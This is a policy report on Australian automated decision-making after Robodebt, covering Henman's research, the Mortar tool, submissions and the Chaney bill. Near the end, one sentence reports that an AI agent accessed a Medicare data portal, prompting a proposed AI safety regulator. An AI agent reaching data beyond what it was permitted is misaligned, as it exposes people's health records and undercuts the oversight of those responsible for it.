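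TIAKIT also depends on an organisation knowing that its staff use AI. An assessment of official systems could easily miss a worker who uses a chatbot in a browser. In 2024 a child protection worker in Victoria used ChatGPT to draft documents, and it described a doll used for sexual purposes as an "age-appropriate toy". The state's information commissioner then banned generative AI in child protection. *As AI Moves Into Therapy, Social Workers are Racing to Set Limits* (Lloyd, 2026) cites a national survey in which many US social workers already used AI at work and most wanted clearer ethical guidelines and more training.

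Detailed outside criticism of TIAKIT is hard to find, so nearly everything known about its performance comes from the people who made it. Other researchers have started from different places. Aislinn Conrad of the University of Iowa has proposed guidelines for agencies that handle child abuse and partner violence, according to Iowa Now's *Using AI in violence prevention should put survivors first, researcher argues* (2026). Conrad's recommendations include keeping people involved in decisions and regularly checking AI systems for discrimination. These checks are closer to the conventional audits that Sleep calls deficit based.

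### Mortar, for reading Centrelink files

When Centrelink stops a person's payment or claims they owe money, a welfare rights lawyer often starts by requesting the person's file under freedom of information law. Centrelink sends a PDF of hundreds of pages, which people in the field call "the brick". ADM+S's *Designing Automated Tools to Support Welfare Rights Advocacy* describes the file as a mass of case notes, screenshots from Centrelink's computers and internal acronyms. The lawyer has to work out from it what the agency decided, when and why.

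A client might say, for example, that she phoned in March to report a new job, while Centrelink says she owes a debt because she didn't report it until June. The record of her call could be a single abbreviated line on page 340. Searching for it takes time the lawyer could spend talking to the client or preparing the argument.

Henman leads the project to speed up this work. The partners include Economic Justice Australia, the Welfare Rights Centre and Services Australia, the agency whose decisions the lawyers are contesting. The agency could help the team decode the records, but software that extracts information from an agency's documents may stop working properly if the agency changes the layout.

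The resulting tool, Mortar, is a desktop application for viewing, managing and navigating these files. Khan, Tran and colleagues (2025) designed and piloted it with welfare rights lawyers, advocacy groups and people who use social services. Henman is the fifth of 12 named authors on the paper, *Mortar*. By contrast, the team's descriptions of TIAKIT's co-design mention only professionals.

Mortar is past the prototype stage, and lawyers can download it. The wider project is still active, and its plans include studying how the software affects lawyers' workflow and capacity to support clients. Henman and Khan are also supervising a master's thesis on welfare advocates' use of a digital tool.

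Mortar's effectiveness should be easier to measure than TIAKIT's. Researchers could time lawyers working on comparable files with and without Mortar, and check whether they found the same facts. Accuracy matters as much as speed, because a lawyer who relies on the software and misses an important fact in the file may lose the case, even after saving several hours. The team does not appear to have published results on either measure.

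## Advice to inquiries and governments

Henman and his colleagues have also advised inquiries and governments on rules that would apply to every agency, whereas TIAKIT and Mortar help only the organisations and lawyers who choose to use them. The University of Queensland's list of his publications shows which of the documents containing this advice he wrote alone.

| Year | Document | Authors |
|---|---|---|
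| 2023 | Submission to the Robodebt Royal Commission | Henman alone |
| 2023 | The Centre's submission to the same commission | Henman first of 12 |
| 2023 | The Centre's reply to a federal discussion paper on safe and responsible AI | Weatherall first of 28, including Henman |
| 2024 | Submission to a parliamentary inquiry into the digital transformation of workplaces | Henman alone |
| 2024 | Submission to a parliamentary inquiry into public sector AI | Weatherall first of nine, including Henman |
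| 2025 | Submission on reform of the law on ADM | Bello y Villarino first of seven, including Henman |
| 2025 | Analysis of Queensland's AI risk framework | Henman alone |

The workplaces inquiry was about the rapid spread of automated decisions and machine learning at work. According to the abstract listed under ADM+S, Henman took a "bigger picture perspective" and wrote about technological change in organisations more generally.

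Henman analysed the Queensland government's Foundation Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment Framework (FAIRA). Any framework for AI raises the problem of how to separate AI from other automation, which led the Centre to study automation as a whole.

### Henman's explanation of Robodebt

In his 2025 article "Robodebt cultures and useful idiots: why Robodebt was not a techno-failure", Henman explains the scheme by pointing to the cultures behind it rather than to a failure of technology. A "useful idiot" is someone who serves a cause without understanding it.

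The public evidence strongly supports this argument. The averaging software worked as the department intended. The error was treating its results as evidence of a debt, which officials chose to do even after government lawyers had raised concerns. Clerks with calculators could have produced the same false debts. Holmes called the scheme "a costly failure of public administration", in a passage reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

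Clerks could not have produced so many debts so quickly. In the lead-up to Christmas 2016, the scheme went from a limited release to more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. Some clerks might also have noticed that averaging made no sense for a casual worker. This is the best argument for blaming the design. Holmes thought that removing people from the process was a key factor in the harm. A more cautious design could have sent every case with irregular earnings to an official.

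Someone would still have had to want that design. Automation explains much of the scheme's size and speed, but not why officials started it or why it ran for years. Henman's emphasis on culture is a more convincing explanation for both.

Other accounts start from the law. LSJ describes a submission to the commission about the legal flaws of a system that put efficiency above people's rights. The scheme was unlawful, but that doesn't explain why officials went ahead with it. The Robodebt Royal Commission's report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), has a section on the checks that might have stopped Robodebt "but did not or could not": the lawyers involved, the tribunal that heard appeals, the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner's office.

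A new law alone may not be enough, because if officials disregarded one law, they could disregard another. The Centre's joint submissions call for both new law and somebody with the power to enforce it.

### The Centre's case for binding rules

In October 2024 the Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit, which examines federal spending and programs, was looking into public sector AI. Weatherall and colleagues argued in their submission that the government should be an "exemplar" of safe and responsible AI but was at high risk of failing.

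Federal agencies already had plenty of guidance, including a national framework for AI assurance and a policy for the responsible use of AI. Weatherall and colleagues thought the rules were too numerous, too inconsistent, and often weak or optional. They judged the federal standards weaker than both a voluntary framework written for private companies and the mandatory rules in comparable countries. People who need income support can't switch providers if they distrust Centrelink's software, as a bank's customers can.

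Their alternative had several parts:

- Rules would apply to government practices, whatever technology an agency used.
- Agencies would also need clear rules for upstream use and for any later move to drop human checks.
- Binding requirements would replace optional ones. At the time the government was proposing "mandatory guardrails", which covered risk management, testing, transparency, accountability and data governance. Weatherall and colleagues supported applying these across the whole economy, and thought them especially important for government.
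- A coordinating body would have the power to impose requirements on federal agencies and monitor whether they complied.

They also agreed with Holmes that the government should clarify the law on automated administrative decisions, and wanted it to update privacy and freedom of information law.

The use of tools upstream of a decision is the hardest of these to regulate. People can usually appeal only a decision, and a score that moves someone's file to the top of a pile may not count as one. The person may never learn that the score exists. But a law that covered every tool feeding into a decision would also cover much harmless software. Binding rules would therefore need to be much stricter for a tool that can stop a payment than for one that books an appointment.

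In *Submission to the Attorney-General Department consultation paper on ADM reform*, Bello y Villarino, Carney and colleagues (2025) responded to the Attorney-General's Department's consultation on the legal framework Holmes had recommended. They argued that the framework should go beyond existing administrative law, cover more than AI, and deal with systemic problems as well as individual cases. If a faulty tool flags 5,000 people and 40 of them appeal and win, the other 4,960 are still affected. An official who can inspect the tool and order the agency to fix it could help all 5,000.

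Henman and the six other people who signed the submission thought the department had concentrated on legislation and neglected enforcement. ADM+S's *Call for a more comprehensive regulatory framework for automated decision-making* (2025) also reports this. The criticism fits Henman's reading of Robodebt, but the joint submission does not necessarily represent his personal view.

### How the government has responded

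The Attorney-General's Department used its consultation paper, *Use of automated decision-making by government*, to ask what protections people needed, and had not proposed a finished law. It spoke with 46 stakeholders, including disability, social security and migration groups. Its questions included whether some uses should be exempt and whether safeguards should depend on risk, as the headings in the Human Technology Institute's *HTI submission Use of ADM by Government* (2025) show. The institute, at the University of Technology Sydney, also wanted law reform and named Robodebt as the reason for the consultation.

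Meanwhile the government dropped the mandatory guardrails that Weatherall and colleagues had supported, and the National AI Plan that followed relied mainly on existing laws. In *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities* (2026), Henry Fraser, a law researcher at QUT, says the guardrails proposal came from two and a half years of consultation and expert advice, and that the government gave almost no explanation for abandoning it. The article, which ADM+S republished, gives Fraser's own view.

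The government tightened its rules for its own agencies with a version of the Policy for the Responsible Use of AI in Government that took effect in December 2025. According to *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026), agencies must keep an internal register of their AI uses, assess the impact of AI tools before using them, name an accountable official for each use and have a process for reporting incidents. They must also publish a general statement about how they use AI.

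These requirements answer part of the 2024 criticism, because some of them are now mandatory. But the policy covers only AI, so it would not have applied to Robodebt, and it is not legislation. Agencies report to the Digital Transformation Agency, but Chaney found it unclear whether that agency makes sure they comply. She cites research from the Centre suggesting that some do not.

New laws that allow automated decisions also have to go through the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal bills. In March 2026 it told officials that it expected such provisions to include transparency requirements and safeguards (Office of Parliamentary Counsel, 2026). It also explained how a law can treat a computer's decision as the decision of a named person, usually the minister or the head of the agency. That settles who is legally responsible, which Henman had worried about in 2020, but it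 doesn't mean that the minister or anyone else has looked at the case.

Despite the guidance, a dispute arose three months later over a bill to change the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for disabled people. A commentary from UTS (2026) called it "baffling" that the government would allow automated decisions in such a sensitive area with so few safeguards, and urged the government to specify which kinds of decisions were safe to automate.

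On 20 July 2026 six ministers and assistant ministers put ADM on a list of AI safety priorities. The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* commits the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, to developing a framework "to better regulate" ADM in federal agencies. The wording covers automation in general and mentions AI as one example, which is closer to the Centre's position than the 2025 policy is. The document leaves open whether the framework will be law and who will enforce it.

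Industry minister Tim Ayres promised a clear code of practice across the public service and "always a person" in the chain of decision-making, Ikonomou reports in *AI used in public service and federal agencies faces new rules*. The ministers gave no date for the new measures, according to Kate Chaney's *Chaney dubious about 'devil in the AI detail'* (2026), and Fraser described the list as mostly old policies.

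### The aged care tool

A tool for setting home care funding shows why involving a person in an automated decision may not be enough. An assessor examines an older person and enters the results into a program, which works out the level of support. For most of a year, the assessor could not change that level, even if it was plainly wrong. Chaney writes that people could wait up to 90 days for a review, and that the reviewer could only assess the person again and put the new information through the same program.

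A person was always involved in this process but could not change the outcome. This also reverses the upstream pattern that Weatherall and colleagues described, because here the human work came first. The tool may run on fixed rules, in which case the federal AI policy may not apply to it.

After complaints, an Ombudsman investigation and a revolt in the Senate, the government agreed to a change. According to Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), it applies only to aged care results that are "clearly incorrect". An assessor who thinks a client needs somewhat more help than the program allows may still have no way to provide it.

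### The Chaney bill

The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that Kate Chaney's Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill, seconded by fellow independent Monique Ryan in September 2026, would carry out Holmes's two recommendations on automation. The bill would require agencies to tell people when they had used automation, let a human override the computer in high-risk cases, and let people get a quick review.

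A computer-generated summary in *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), from the independent parliamentary tracker OPAX, adds that the bill would stop agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions. It would not give agencies any new power to automate, which would still have to come from another law.

Chaney's March policy paper explains the thinking behind the bill. It covers any decision that an automated process makes or "materially influences", with or without AI. It treats cancelling a Centrelink payment as a possible high-risk use and proposes that outside reviewers be able to remake such decisions without the software. Chaney accepts that a large number of reviews could burden agencies, and suggests that some low-risk uses may not need review rights.

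| | Centre's joint submissions | Federal AI policy, December 2025 | Framework announced in July 2026 | Chaney's bill and policy paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers systems that are not AI? | Yes | No | Yes, as worded | Yes |
| Covers upstream use? | Yes | Only if it uses AI | Not stated | Yes, if it materially influences a decision |
| Binding? | Yes | Yes, but not in law | Not stated | Yes, in law |
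| Who checks? | A coordinating body with power to impose and monitor rules | Agencies report to the Digital Transformation Agency | Not stated | The Commonwealth Ombudsman |

The bill is much closer to the Centre's proposals than current policy is. Chaney and the Centre both drew on Holmes's recommendations, which could explain most of the overlap, so the similarity does not show that the Centre shaped the bill. The clearest documented link is Chaney's use of the Centre's research on agencies that do not follow the AI policy. No public source appears to connect Henman's own submissions with the bill or the July announcement.

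The bill and the Centre's proposals differ most on enforcement. Under the bill, the Commonwealth Ombudsman would run a public register of automated systems, review agencies' use of them and carry out audits. Ombudsmen usually investigate and recommend, whereas the Centre wanted a body that could impose requirements. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was also one of the checks that failed to stop Robodebt. Chaney's paper acknowledges part of the problem and calls for an independent body with enough money and power to do the job.

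A register would at least give the Ombudsman a starting point. Kate Chaney MP cites findings that at least 23 federal agencies used automated decision-making and only four said so explicitly on their websites.

Chaney also surveyed her electorate, Curtin in Western Australia, and received 761 responses. Nearly 80 per cent supported mandatory rules in legislation, and nearly 85 per cent wanted people to be told about automation. Fewer, nearly 65 per cent, supported publishing details of how each system works. People who answer a politician's survey about automation may care about it more than most, so the figures are a poor guide to national opinion.

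The bill has little chance of passing without government support. Andrew Wilkie, also an independent, introduced an earlier bill in August 2025 that included oversight of ADM in social security. It is still before the House of Representatives, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Responding to Robodebt) Bill 2025* (2025).

Parliament has a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which the House voted to appoint on 20 August 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). The government has also proposed an AI safety regulator after an AI agent accessed a Medicare data portal, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. If the regulator's powers cover only AI, it will be of little use to someone with a complaint about a rule-based benefits system.

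As of early December 2026, the general framework that Holmes recommended more than three years ago is still not law. A narrower duty starts on 10 December under privacy law. Gliddon and Pollock (2026) explain in *OAIC seeking input on incoming automated decision-making obligation* that privacy policies will have to describe the kinds of personal information that computer programs use to make decisions with significant effects on people, and the types of those decisions. The Privacy Act covers most federal agencies and many companies, so departments should have to comply too. But a person won't be able to learn from a general description whether a computer cut her payment, or use it to change the result.
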